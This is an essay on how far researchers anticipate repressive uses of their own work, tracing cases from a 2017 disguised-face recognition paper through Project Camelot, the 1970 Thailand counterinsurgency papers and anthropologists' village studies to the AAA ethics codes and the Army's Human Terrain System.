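# How well AI researchers anticipate repressive uses of their own work

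## What counts as foreseeing a repressive use

Some AI research ends up helping governments watch, sort or punish people, and the researchers do not always foresee this. *Disguised Face Identification (DFI) with Facial KeyPoints using Spatial Fusion Convolutional Network* (Singh, Reddy and colleagues, 2017) described a way to recognise people who hide part of the face behind a scarf, a cap or sunglasses. Amarjot Singh, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, told VICE for its article *AI Will Soon Identify Protesters With Their Faces Partly Concealed* that he had been "just trying to focus on criminals", and that he had no good answer to how anyone might keep the method from authoritarian regimes.

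The problem predates AI. In the 1960s the US government paid social scientists to study rebellions abroad, and some of their work served counterinsurgency, the military, police and political action that a government and its allies take to defeat an armed or political rebellion. Today the researchers are mostly engineers. Some work on computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Others supply methods for predictive policing, in which police use statistical or machine-learning forecasts to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. Nearly all such work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both benign and harmful purposes.

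### Repressive use and foresight

A repressive use is a use by a state, or on its behalf, to monitor, intimidate, punish or control people for their politics, identity or protest, or to police a group in ways that deny its rights. This excludes ordinary police work, such as searching a face database for a robber, but includes a police force using the same software to search for people who attended a demonstration. Russian authorities used facial recognition to track down a man who had protested alone in the Moscow metro, and the European Court of Human Rights held in *Glukhin v. Russia* that they had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

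Scholars of protest often define repression more broadly. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, by Earl, Maher and Pan, includes both acts meant to raise the costs of activism and acts that do raise them, whatever the motive. Including the second kind matters for research because a city may scare a neighbourhood away from politics with cameras it bought to catch burglars. The paper reviews 192 studies and, according to Scientific American, shows local police forces, corporations and powerful individuals attempting digital control, so repression can also occur under a democratic government. Under the narrower, state-centred definition, a company that spies on its critics engages in repression if it does so for a ministry, but not if it does so for its own ends.

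Foreseeing a use means naming it before it happens, specifically enough that someone could check it later. "Police could use this to identify demonstrators who wear scarves" counts because it names the user, the target and the act. A statement like "This technology could be misused" does not count, because no event could prove it wrong. Many researchers worry about what states may do with AI in general, which is different from foreseeing uses of their own paper, method or dataset. A person can sign an open letter against mass surveillance and never ask what a security service might do with the images on the lab's website. Researchers can also foresee a use without disapproving of it, as when an engineer builds a tracking system for an interior ministry.

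### Why "unintended" is not "unanticipated"

Public arguments about such cases tend to confuse "unanticipated" consequences with "unintended" ones. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton used "unanticipated" for consequences of action, good or bad, that the actor did not foresee. He listed reasons why people fail to foresee them, including ignorance, error, and an interest in the immediate result so strong that they do not consider anything beyond it. Later writers mostly replaced his word with "unintended", which changed the meaning. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a study based on interviews with 20 computer scientists, explains that people cannot have intended a consequence they did not anticipate, but they may clearly anticipate one without intending it. For example, a driver who speeds to a wedding knows that speeding endangers cyclists but does not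 intend to endanger them.

Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock's argument that loose use of "unintended" lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". A researcher who replies to criticism with "we never intended this" may be sincere and may still have foreseen the use.

"Unanticipated" harms should also be divided into two kinds. *Addressing Harms* (Griffin, 2024), by a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that speaks for computing research, separates "justifiably unforeseen" harms from "willfully unforeseen" ones. Harms are willfully unforeseen when people had reasons not to look for them. The task force holds researchers responsible for what they should have foreseen, even if they did not foresee it.

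### Sorting the cases

Whether the researchers foresaw a repressive use, and whether one followed, are separate matters. Crossing them gives four kinds of case.

| | A repressive use followed | No repressive use followed |
|---|---|---|
| **The researchers foresaw one** | (a) Foreseen harm: they named the use and the work went on, whether they wanted the use, put up with it or tried to prevent it | (b) False alarm, or a warning that worked |
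| **The researchers did not foresee one** | (c) Surprise: nobody could have known, or nobody looked | (d) Nothing foreseen and nothing happened, presumably the fate of most papers |

The cell for false alarms can include warnings that worked. If a team warns that border police could misuse a dataset, withholds the dataset, and no misuse follows, the warning looks mistaken even though it may have prevented the misuse. Merton also noticed that a prediction can change the course of events and so defeat itself. The cell for foreseen harm includes both the contractor who wanted the result and the worried scientist who published anyway. Both foresaw the use, but their responsibility may differ a great deal.

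To place a real case in the table one needs answers to four questions.

1. Who paid for the work, and for what stated purpose?
2. What did the authors write or say about its uses beforehand?
3. What did others then do with it?
4. Who warned first?

Researchers' own statements are the best evidence that they foresaw a repressive use, but the lack of such statements is weak evidence that they did not. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), an analysis of more than 40,000 computer-vision papers and patents from three decades, reports pervasive wording that obscures the extent of surveillance. An author who writes of "objects" in a "scene" may know that the objects are pedestrians. Contracts and grant proposals often state a purpose that the published paper leaves out, so they can show that somebody expected a military or police use even where the paper reads like pure mathematics.

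Evidence of downstream use, meaning what others do with a method, dataset or model after release, has to come from other records, such as patents, procurement files, court cases and journalism. The first warning often comes from outside the laboratory. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised the danger that the disguised-face paper posed to protesters on Twitter. Manning reports in *Masked Protesters Can't Hide From this New Facial Recognition AI* that Singh had seen such criticism online and accepted that the concern was valid. This is foresight of a kind, though it came late and from other people's criticism.

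### Four rival explanations

Where researchers did not act on a danger, or never mentioned it, people explain the failure in quite different ways.

Perhaps the researchers did not think of the repressive use. Their work gives them little occasion to. Singh and colleagues measured the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions of features such as the nose and eyebrows, which can be done well without thinking about the police. The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed thought such reflection important but rarely practised it, and they had no formal method for it. The consortium's task force adds that people who create a technology often work far from those it affects, who may see the harm at once. If the failure is one of attention, a well-chosen question or an afternoon with the right people ought to bring the use to mind.

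A less charitable account is that researchers did foresee repressive uses, and their institutions rewarded them for continuing. Tenure and promotion depend on publications and grants. A researcher who dwells on what a secret police could do with the method gains nothing by it, while the harm falls years later on strangers, quite possibly in another country. Researchers can continue without malice, and holding back looks futile if a rival group will publish the same result within months. In the task force's version, incentives act earlier and keep people from asking about repressive uses at all, which makes the effect hard to tell from honest inattention. Letters and internal memos are valuable here because they can show what people knew when they chose to continue.

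Another view is that nobody could have foreseen the use. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gives an example in *The Republic of Science* (1962). In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel about the practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. Within months, the atomic bomb had become one. If two such thinkers could miss a use forty years after the theory appeared, it seems unreasonable to expect a graduate student to foresee what a foreign ministry will do with a paper on image recognition. The task force also concedes that computing research can be very distant from its applications in both time and ideas.

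But when Polanyi and Russell sat in the studio, physicists in New Mexico had been working on the bomb for nearly two years. The use these two eminent outsiders could not foresee was obvious to specialists, so whether a use is foreseeable depends on whom one asks. It also depends on how directly the use follows from the work. The task force contrasts first-order effects, such as the gain from a faster processor, with indirect ones, such as the rise in emissions when more efficient cars lead people to drive more. Much repressive use is first-order. A state that uses a disguised-face recogniser to pick masked demonstrators out of a crowd is using it for the task it was built for, but on different people.

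The last explanation is that researchers' foresight matters little because states and funders make the decisions. Tufekci made this point about the disguised-face paper, which she thought minor. The real work, she wrote, would be done "with nation-state data—not by grad students". The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) describes how research sponsors, entrepreneurs, investors, corporate leaders and purchasers all make choices between a research result and a deployed system. A scientist who foresees a misuse and refuses to take part may therefore change only who writes the paper. The National Academies committee still sees a role for researchers, who know the limits of their methods better than anyone. It argues that they can make misuse less likely by stating those limits and the intended scope, and that they can inform the public and advise governments.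 This argument is weakest when a government wants the misuse.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can still control a technology in its early stages but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in the technology have by then gathered around it and obstruct the controls. Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose errors they can correct and to keep several options open, rather than to try to predict better. Genus and Stirling think the many scholars who cite his dilemma have partly neglected this advice.

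### What the record can and cannot show

Anyone who judges these cases already knows how they ended, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more likely beforehand than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975 with short historical vignettes. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of that experiment, in 2021 with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Evidence for the bias extends well beyond that design, and the review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports it in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation and legal judgment, among other settings. The review also finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might help. For cases of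 repressive use, this is a reason to rely on dated documents written before the use, and to distrust anyone's later memory of having known or of having had no idea.

The public also learns of cases mostly through scandals. Reporters write about a method that police used against a minority but have no reason to write about the thousands that nobody misused, so most known cases fall in the left-hand column of the table. That column gives one measure of foresight, the share of actual repressive uses that researchers foresaw, or a/(a + c). The share of harmless papers that drew a warning, b/(b + d), matters just as much, but nobody has counted the harmless papers.

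Even if researchers foresee the same share of repressive uses, their warnings are less useful when more harmless papers carry them too. Suppose that 50 papers out of 10,000 later served repression, and that the researchers had foreseen the use in half of them. If 100 of the harmless papers carried a similar warning, one warning in five was right, and an ethics committee would have good reason to take a warning seriously. If 5,000 of them did, about one in 200 was right, and the committee would learn almost nothing from a warning.

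The right-hand column is also unreliable because states hide what they do. *How repressive regimes use facial recognition technology* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2024) recounts that the public learned only in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches against Clearview AI's face database. The company had scraped billions of images from social media and other sources without permission. This stayed hidden even in a country with a free press. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Give State (Repression) a Chance*, even specialists in state repression have little on record about what governments covertly do to their challengers. "No repressive use followed" therefore often means that nobody has found one yet, and an apparent false alarm may turn out to have been a correct forecast. Some evidence emerges with time. Historians can now read contracts and letters from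 the 1960s that governments and universities once kept to themselves, but no such archive exists yet for most AI research.

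## Counterinsurgency social science in the 1960s and 1970s

Enough of those records are now open for historians to reconstruct what American social scientists knew about the wars their research served. The historian Joy Rohde drew on an Army research office's planning papers and State Department cables for *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (2007). For *Cold War Anthropology* (2016), the anthropologist David Price filed hundreds of Freedom of Information Act requests with the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon.

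Research reached the military in two ways. Agencies commissioned some of it to meet their own needs, and the researchers could usually learn the purpose from the contract. Soldiers, police and spies also appropriated ordinary scholarship without asking the author. Contractors trying to foresee how their work would be used had to ask what the sponsor would do with it, but a scholar writing a village study had to think of possible users without knowing of any sponsor.

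### Project Camelot

In August 1964 the leaders of the US Army asked for a study of whether it was possible to build an early-warning system for internal conflict in foreign countries, "together with concepts for early Army reaction systems". The Special Operations Research Office (SORO), an Army-funded centre at American University in Washington, took on the work and named it Project Camelot. Its planners expected to spend four to six million dollars over three to four years and to produce at least forty reports. It was larger than any previous social science project in the postwar United States.

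In the first year, the researchers would build a model of the social conditions behind revolution. They borrowed the political scientist Harry Eckstein's distinction between the preconditions of a revolution, such as deep divisions in a society, and its precipitants, the events that set off the violence. They would then test the model on 21 past cases, from Argentina in 1943 to Turkey in 1960. Next, they would spend two years studying five countries that seemed close to revolt, listed in February 1965 as Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela. Finally, they would study a single country to see whether the model could predict anything. The Army would get a warning system and statistically tested procedures for preventing revolutions.

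The staff knew that the Army would use their work. In an internal task statement of December 1964, titled "Methods for Predicting and Influencing Social Change and Internal War Potential", SORO promised to help the Army plan "advisory and assistance operations in developing nations". The social scientists did not regard this as repression. Jessie Bernard, a sociologist on the project, wrote that the work was driven by the conviction that people could achieve peacefully the goals they sought by violence. Her colleague Robert Boguslaw described a search for "nonmilitary and nonviolent solutions to international problems". SORO's director, Theodore Vallance, told a House subcommittee that the name Camelot stood for a stable society with peace and justice for all. All three gave these accounts after the scandal broke, when they had good reason to present their motives favorably. Rohde, who has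 read the planning papers, nevertheless thinks they were sincere.

Rex Hopper, who directed the project, worried about repression in general. He was a sociologist who had first gone to Latin America as a missionary and had studied its revolutions since the 1930s. In a 1964 essay he warned that computers would put masses of Americans out of work and leave a small elite in charge of a "militarized and cybernatized totalitarianism". His warning was about the United States, but at the time he was designing a forecasting tool for an army to use abroad. SORO required every employee to hold a secret clearance, which Price notes kept out anyone beyond a narrow range of political views. The office therefore probably had few people who would have voiced doubts about the Army's good intentions.

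The Special Operations Research Office (SORO) invited the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung to a conference on Project Camelot, its Army-funded counterinsurgency study, and he declined. According to Irving Louis Horowitz, the sociologist who edited the first book on the affair, Galtung could not accept that the American army was a force for progress, and he objected to any military-funded study of counterinsurgency. In the spring of 1965 Galtung was working in Chile when Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist and paid SORO consultant, arrived in Santiago to look for collaborators. Nutini told Chilean scholars that the National Science Foundation was the sponsor and that eminent sociologists had joined, including Robert K. Merton, who had not. Galtung had a copy of the task statement, which named the Army, and he showed Chilean colleagues what it contained.

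Library of Congress staff later concluded that Nutini had erased every reference to the Defense Department from the papers he carried. Nutini maintained that Camelot officials had told him to mention only "American Government agencies". On either account, someone foresaw how Chileans would react to the sponsor's name and chose to hide it.

Chile had never been on Project Camelot's list of countries to study, but on 12 June 1965 a Communist newspaper there announced that the Yankees were studying an invasion. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies promised an inquiry, and the American ambassador, who had known nothing of Nutini's visit, sent an angry cable to Washington. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara cancelled Camelot on 8 July, before the research had begun.

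Historians disagree about why Project Camelot was cancelled. Mark Solovey treats its collapse as the start of an "epistemological revolution", in which scholars stopped believing that social science could be free of politics. Rohde thinks the project's ideas had little to do with the cancellation. The Defense Department was spending more than twenty million dollars on social research in 1965, while the State Department's research bureau had $125,000, and State officials used the uproar to push the Pentagon out of foreign policy. Price replies that this goes too far, since a counterinsurgency project had caused the trouble. The documents support Rohde on the timing, because someone, almost certainly in the State Department, leaked the story to the press just as the Pentagon was refusing to compromise.

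The quarrel also determined President Johnson's remedy, which gave the State Department power to vet government-sponsored research abroad. The council it set up reviewed 284 projects in its first two years and refused six. One official said clearance meant only that a project was "not likely to prove seriously embarrassing to the Government". The reviewers did not ask what a study might do to the people in it. In 40 per cent of cases in the first year they attached extra conditions, typically more secrecy or closer coordination with American missions. The added secrecy made it less likely that a critic like Galtung would see a task statement.

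Seymour Deitchman's memoir *The Best-Laid Schemes* (1976) gives a view from inside the Pentagon, where he ran counterinsurgency research at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Deitchman calls the programme "a great experiment in social research", and he took his title from Robert Burns's poem to a mouse, in which foresight "may be vain". The book is good evidence of how officials felt but weaker evidence of what they foresaw. He admits that some events survive only in the memories of those present, including his own, and he omits many names to spare colleagues whom critics had attacked. When he reread the text for the 2014 edition, he found its relevance "uncannily unchanged". He thought it reasonable to ask social scientists again for insight into foreign peoples, and his preface does not treat the aim itself as a mistake.

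SORO meanwhile kept running smaller studies of the same kind. One of them, Project Simpatico, surveyed Colombian villagers about the government, the army and rural bandits. Elected officials in Colombia then tried to use it to gather information for a coming election, and the project ended in another scandal. The planners had worried about insurgents and the press, but politicians in the host government had the most obvious use for a survey of political attitudes.

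### The Thailand papers

In 1970 a research assistant copied papers from the files of Michael Moerman, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and gave them to the Student Mobilization Committee, which campaigned against the Vietnam War. The students sent the documents to Eric Wolf and Joseph Jorgensen, who sat on the ethics committee of the American Anthropological Association, and then published excerpts on 2 April. That November Wolf and Jorgensen described the papers in "Anthropology on the Warpath in Thailand", an essay in the New York Review of Books.

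Thailand's government, an American ally, faced communist guerrillas in its border provinces. In December 1967 a private contractor, the American Institutes for Research, asked ARPA to fund research on which economic and social programmes made villagers less receptive to the guerrillas. ARPA paid more than a million dollars. In the proposal, the institutes' staff gave the example of offering food in exchange for services. If the offer had little effect, they wrote, "it can probably be strengthened by burning the crops". They also listed "assassinating key spokesmen" among the measures that governments and insurgents use against each other, and wrote that social scientists could help to design every type of operation on the list. They expected the findings to apply also to "disadvantaged sub-cultures" in the United States. Decades later, Army grants supported research on forecasting crime in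 American cities.

These authors specified who would use their work, against whom, and for what, which makes this the clearest case of foresight in the record. They did so to win a contract, not to warn anyone. Wolf and Jorgensen asked whether such people meant what they wrote or were only trying to sell their work, and concluded that they meant it.

Most of the anthropologists in the documents, including Lauriston Sharp, Herbert Phillips, Steven Piker and Moerman, had played a milder role, advising American agencies or sitting on their panels. One panel, the Academic Advisory Council for Thailand, was a group of scholars who advised the US aid agency. Its minutes listed "civil security at the village level" as the top priority, to be pursued chiefly through aid to the Thai police. A Tribal Data Center in the northern city of Chiang Mai had also invited scholars to a meeting and sent them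 a draft data card for recording each hill village's map coordinates, the names of its headman and other influential people, and the weapons on hand. The ethics committee concluded that "anthropologists are being used in large programs of counter-insurgency".

The accused answered in different ways. Sharp wrote that the council dealt with farming, land tenure and schooling, and that none of its research concerned "banditry, terrorism, or insurgency". Moerman, who called his work development, said he had advised the aid agency since 1964 because American policy rested on ignorance and he wanted to improve it. Piker sent the committee two of his papers, from 1966 and 1969, opposing American military policy in the region. Phillips said there was no secret to expose, since any social scientist who had spent a week in Thailand knew what ARPA was doing there.

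Sharp's defence is hard to reconcile with the minutes or with public testimony. In June 1969 an official of the aid agency had told a Senate subcommittee that about three-quarters of its effort in Thailand went to counterinsurgency. Counterinsurgency included building wells, roads and schools, so a scholar could advise on land tenure in good conscience and still serve the sponsor's purpose. Phillips knew that purpose beforehand and hoped to make it less harmful. In a letter of May 1967 he described ARPA's people as "intelligent, but bumbling" and argued that advising them, despite the moral dilemmas, was more responsible than condemning them from the sidelines.

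Charles Keyes, another member of the council, saw the general danger earlier than most. In January 1967 he travelled to Washington to protest against ARPA's spending on social research in Thailand, and he warned colleagues by letter that nobody doing fieldwork there would be able to ignore it. Yet he joined the advisory council in 1968 and did not notice the same danger there. In April 1970 he wrote that he had only just learned of the council's part in counterinsurgency.

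Some anthropologists thought the charge itself was confused. A. J. F. Köbben, who had lived in the Netherlands under German occupation, wrote to the New York Review of Books in April 1971 that he was grateful to the American anthropologists who had helped to defeat Germany and Japan. He thought that research that helps a government win a war was not shameful in itself, and that its ethics depended on the research and the war. This is a fair objection to any blanket rule against such research, but it applies less well to the Thai case, where the government wanted to control the villagers being studied.

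The association's board rebuked Wolf and Jorgensen for identifying themselves as committee members when they commented on the documents, but did not take up the substance of their comments. Both resigned from the committee. George Foster, the association's president, compared their use of the stolen papers to an indictment based on an illegal wiretap. The board then appointed an inquiry under Margaret Mead, the best-known anthropologist in the country. Mead's committee cleared the consultants and censured their accusers. It reasoned that anthropologists had long worked in community development and that such work was "counterinsurgent only for present funding purposes". Even so, the committee said that the central files of the research centre in Chiang Mai might one day guide military strikes.

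In November 1971, members of the American Anthropological Association rejected the report of Margaret Mead's committee on anthropologists' work in Thailand, voting down the first part by 308 to 74. The dispute helped shape the profession's later codes of ethics. Mead later oversaw the destruction of the 7,000 pages her committee had collected, including statements from anthropologists on both sides, so nobody can now use them to establish who had known what.

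### Delmos Jones and the case against publishing

Delmos Jones, who never worked for ARPA, went to northern Thailand in 1965 as a Cornell doctoral student. He had a Ford Foundation fellowship to compare villages of the Lahu, one of the hill peoples. His family lived in Chiang Mai, near a small American radar and communications base, and they assumed that someone was running intelligence operations from the town. He finished his thesis in 1967 without mentioning any of this. Price observes that mentioning it would have been unusual and ill-advised for a doctoral student.

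Jones returned in 1970 on a Fulbright fellowship and found many more Americans engaged in such work. Linda Jones, then his wife, told Price in 2008 that an American approached them at dinner in a hotel, said he was collecting information on the hill tribes for ARPA, and asked for help. When her husband showed no interest, the man replied that it did not matter, because they had already computerised and indexed all of Jones's papers and notes. After about five months Jones told the local American information office that he wanted to go home, but the officials refused to pay the fare until he threatened to publish what he knew. She was recalling these events almost forty years later, and the details of the dinner may have become more vivid with retelling.

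Linda Jones also remembered that he worried about anthropologists' reports, which routinely included the names of village leaders, population counts and locations. Officials suspected hill villages of sheltering communists and were forcibly moving whole villages to the valleys, where the villagers had no experience of farming the land and the Thai population despised them. An official planning such a removal would need the same facts that every good ethnographer recorded.

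Jones wrote in *Current Anthropology* in 1971 that hardly anyone had studied the hill peoples until the early 1960s, when "a rash of Western social scientists flooded the area". He did not think it a coincidence that funding for such research had grown as the hills gained military importance. ARPA controlled and paid for a Thai Information Center that held more than 15,000 documents. Jones argued that the more its users could read about a people, the more easily they could devise ways of manipulating them, whatever the author's intentions or source of funding. He wrote that those who had done basic research in Thailand, himself included, "might as well have taken" ARPA's money.

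He concluded from this that anthropologists should weigh the political implications of research and publication and "cease doing both where the situation warrants". He thought people who openly supported counterinsurgency out of conviction could at least be respected, but he called researchers unethical if they hid behind the idea of pure research while their work helped preserve the status quo.

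Wolf and Jorgensen had read Jones's article before publication, and their essay described him, without naming him, as a "lone dissenter" who had refused to hand over his data. Jones objected in a letter to the New York Review of Books in July 1971. He had published on the people he studied, and he did not want anyone to think that government agencies lacked those publications. "I wish now that I had the insight then that I have now," he wrote, adding that hindsight was "the cheapest commodity on the market". Wolf and Jorgensen apologised for presenting him as the only hero of the affair. Price summarises the letter as saying that Jones had chosen not to publish his findings, but that could be true only of his later work, if at all.

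Jones had a better chance than most researchers in this history to claim foresight he had lacked, but he did not do so. His account also suggests that inattention and incentives are hard to separate. He had noticed the base and the aircraft in 1965, but he had a thesis to finish, and nothing in his training encouraged him to connect them with his research.

Jones's remedy has obvious drawbacks. Price points out that universities promote people who publish, so a discipline that followed Jones's advice would gradually lose those who took it most seriously. Jones had also urged researchers to declare their politics in print, but declaring sympathy in a book does not conceal the village it describes. He thought the problem extended well beyond Thailand. Social scientists were then beginning to do research in poor Black neighbourhoods in American cities, and he wanted them to ask about each project,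 "does this study really need to be made".

### Village studies in military hands

Georges Condominas, a French ethnographer, spent 1948 and 1949 in a village of the Mnong Gar, a people of Vietnam's central highlands, and published his account in French in 1957. According to Kirkus Reviews' 1977 notice of the English edition, *We Have Eaten the Forest*, he charged in a 1972 speech that the CIA had translated the book without his permission and given it to the US Army's Special Forces, while the Department of Commerce took formal responsibility. In 1974 the government was still refusing to admit it. According to Price, Special Forces used the translation in armed campaigns.

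By 1962 the South Vietnamese president, Ngo Dinh Diem, had banned the Mnong Gar's language and customs, driven them from their valley and put them in Special Forces camps, so the soldiers who had the translation were in charge of the people it described.

Condominas could hardly have predicted this, since the Green Berets did not exist when he did his fieldwork. But he could reasonably have expected that some army would one day want to know how the villagers lived. Kingdoms and colonial powers had fought over the highlands for centuries, and France was at war with the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, while he was in the village. That expectation was probably too vague to act on, because it applied to every ethnography of the region and would not have helped him decide which pages to leave out.

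The American anthropologist Gerald Hickey both produced commissioned research and appropriated the work of others. He spent much of the war in Vietnam writing for the RAND Corporation, a research company that served the military. His 1964 report on the highland peoples relied mainly on French ethnographers and historians, who had written without RAND's readers in mind. It described how villages formed alliances by blood oath, who sat on their tribunals and which leaders were influential. These facts came from ordinary scholarship, and Hickey arranged them for people who were fighting a war in the area.

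Even commissioned researchers may know little about the project they are working on. In the 1950s the Army paid for handbooks on foreign countries. A research organisation at Yale assigned the writing to universities, where graduate students compiled it from library books, and Army staff later added the classified parts. Andre Gunder Frank, who became a famous critic of American power in Latin America, wrote some of this material as a student at Chicago. He told Price in 1996 that he had given it little thought because it was at the level of a school textbook, and that he had not known what was going on, except that a colonel once came to check on the students.

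### Research that nobody used

The military often could not use social science as it hoped, though critics tended to assume it could. In the summer of 1967, officials met social scientists in Massachusetts to consider setting up a standing advisory group. One official, asked whether he was looking for dialogue, answered, "I want tools." The government concluded that the social scientists had offered none and decided against the group. The American Institutes for Research, which had won a million dollars in funding, sent a team to a district in north-eastern Thailand, and the team reported, "Villages differ." In 1964 SORO produced a study of witchcraft and magic in the Congo, where rebels reportedly believed that charms would protect them from bullets. The study considered how an army might exploit such beliefs, but recommended disciplined troops who could shoot accurately.

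In 1962 Hickey and a colleague, John Donnell, studied the strategic hamlets, fortified settlements into which the South Vietnamese government moved villagers to cut them off from the guerrillas. They did not oppose the programme, but they reported that forced labour, lost crops and debt would turn farmers against it. Hickey recalled that one report was suppressed and the other ignored. The officers who overthrew Diem in 1963 ended the programme at once, citing many of the problems that Hickey and Donnell had reported.

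Condominas, who had more cause for anger than almost anyone, thought Jones had gone too far. He accused his colleagues of a "double exaggeration", overrating both the military's ability to understand an ethnography and the chance that an officer who did understand one could persuade an army to act on it. For police work, he added, officials needed little more than population data, which a border police sergeant could collect. Kerry Fosher, an anthropologist who worked for the Marine Corps, opened her foreword to Deitchman's memoir with an older version of the complaint, Alexander Leighton's quip that administrators use social science as drunks use lampposts, "for support rather than illumination".

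Accusers also made mistakes. At the meeting that rejected Mead's report, Wolf read aloud from a 1965 study of how best to spot human targets in Southeast Asian rice fields, and said a member of the association had written it. The author shared a name with a member who was an archaeologist, but was not an anthropologist.

Camelot is harder to count as a false alarm. No invasion of Chile followed from it and no model of revolution reached the Army, but protest stopped the project before anyone could learn whether it would do harm. The Simpatico survey drew political interference with a far smaller budget, so it would be rash to assume that Camelot would have been harmless. Its model would probably have failed as a forecast, but officials could still have used the interviews.

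Condominas was right that armies rarely change their plans because a scholar has explained a culture to them, but a list of names is easy to use. In 1982, seven years after the war, Hickey published a book on the highlands that listed a hundred highland leaders with their ethnic group, religion and approximate date of birth. The Vietnamese government was still fighting a highland autonomy movement. According to the anthropologist Oscar Salemink, whose research Price reports, security officials began arresting everyone on the list once the book reached Vietnam, and the prisoners were gradually released after a Vietnamese ethnologist intervened.

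No sponsor had asked for the list, and the Americans Hickey had advised for years had left. He had urged Saigon to support the movement in 1967 and knew it well enough to see who might want such a list. He was very upset when Salemink told him what had happened.

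## The ethics codes of anthropology and the Human Terrain System

When Hickey published his list of highland leaders in 1982, his profession already had a rule that covered it. The American Anthropological Association's *Principles of Professional Responsibility* (1971) committed members to considering the "foreseeable repercussions" of their fieldwork and publications for the people they studied. The effect of this rule is easiest to judge from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when the US Army recruited social scientists to work with its brigades.

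### Rules about secrecy and harm

In 1948 the American Anthropological Association urged sponsors to let scholars publish without censorship, provided that publication did not harm the people they had studied. Project Camelot later turned the association's attention to spying. According to the association's ethics handbook, many people came to fear that anthropologists were gathering intelligence for the government, some of them unknowingly.

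The association responded with a statement in March 1967. It told universities to stay out of clandestine activities and scholars not to let anyone use the title of anthropologist as cover for intelligence work. Most of its warnings concerned damage to anthropology. Members wrote that Defense Department money might "create an extra hazard in the conduct of fieldwork" and close countries to later researchers. They also attacked the State Department's new council for vetting research abroad as a potential censor. They wrote much less about protecting the people under study, mainly that researchers should respect those people's privacy.

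Members adopted the 1971 Principles a year after the students published the Thailand papers. The Principles put the interests of the people being studied first in any conflict, and advised anthropologists to drop a project if they could not plan a way to avoid harming those people. By 1986, researchers also had to tell the groups likely to be affected what consequences they anticipated. Before taking money, they had to consider a sponsor's purposes in light of its "past behavior". Judging a sponsor by its record is the most practical of these duties because it calls for research more than imagination.

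The Principles also banned secret research and any report to a sponsor that the public could not read. This ban is in tension with the duty to protect people, because an anthropologist could obey it and still give a security service the information it wanted. Delmos Jones had argued that officials learned about the Thai hill villages from openly published research, and Hickey's list appeared in a book that anyone could buy.

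Enforcement was weak from the start. The members wrote in 1971 that they did not intend the Principles to punish anyone, though they allowed colleagues to inquire into a member's conduct. Mäkelä (2008) compared the codes of 1971, 1990 and 1998 and found that the text had grown by 37 per cent, much less than the codes of some other learned societies. The revisions of the 1990s loosened the ban on secrecy. In its *AAA Ethics Code* (2009), the American Anthropological Association said that it "does not adjudicate claims for unethical behavior" and that the code existed to encourage discussion and education.

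### What the Human Terrain teams collected

In 2005 Montgomery McFate, an anthropologist, and Andrea Jackson proposed a Pentagon office for cultural knowledge, because commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan understood too little about the local people. The Army turned the idea into the Human Terrain System. *The Human Terrain System*, Sims's history published by the Army War College, dates the first deployment to February 2007, when a team of five joined a brigade in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. McFate had planned a trial of five teams, but within months the regional command asked for one with every brigade. The programme eventually had 31 teams and a budget of about $150 million a year.

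A typical team had a leader, one or two social scientists, some analysts with local knowledge and a research manager. They interviewed villagers and officials, and recorded who the local leaders were, which tribes and factions they belonged to, what they quarrelled about and how people earned a living. Their software could map social groups and draw link charts, which show who is connected to whom. The results went into an archive for the military and other government agencies. The research manager's duties included fitting the team's work into the brigade's intelligence collection. Much of this resembled the data card for hill villages in Chiang Mai.

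Some of what the teams learned could clearly help the people they talked to. In Paktia province in 2007, a team's anthropologist noticed an unusual number of poor widows, whose sons had good reason to join the insurgents for the pay. American officers set up job training for the widows. Sims describes an angry Afghan shouting at a team member and a British patrol as they crossed a wheat field in Helmand in 2011. The man complained that the soldiers had wanted farmers to grow wheat instead of opium poppies and were now walking through the crop.

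McFate defended the programme by arguing that soldiers who understood a society would use less violence in it. She thought anthropologists had retreated into their universities after Vietnam and should come out again. David Matsuda, a social scientist with a team in Iraq, called the programme a chance "to anthropologize the military" and said he went there to save lives. Colonel Martin Schweitzer, whose brigade received the first team, told Congress in 2008 that the team's help had cut his unit's combat operations by 60 to 70 per cent.

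Critics feared that the military would use the same information to choose targets. An officer can use a chart of the influential men in a valley to decide whom to consult, but also whom to arrest or kill. Choosing targets by tribe or political loyalty would be a repressive use. The programme's own supporters gave critics a reason to expect this when military analysts, in an article outlining the system, called it "a CORDS for the 21st Century". CORDS was an American pacification programme in Vietnam that worked alongside the Phoenix Program, which used information from CORDS to capture and assassinate suspected supporters of the communist guerrillas.

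Roberto González, an anthropologist at San Jose State University, pressed this comparison in *A Phoenix Rising*. He also traced the phrase "human terrain" to a 1968 congressional committee report on the Black Panthers and other militants. The phrase's origin proves little about the programme, but the history of CORDS was the kind of evidence anthropologists were supposed to consult under the 1971 Principles.

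### The association's warning

The executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) condemned the Human Terrain System on 31 October 2007, less than nine months after the first team arrived in Khost. It warned that commanders might use the teams' information for "identifying and selecting specific populations as targets of U.S. military operations". The warning was specific enough to check later because it identified the user, the act and the people at risk.

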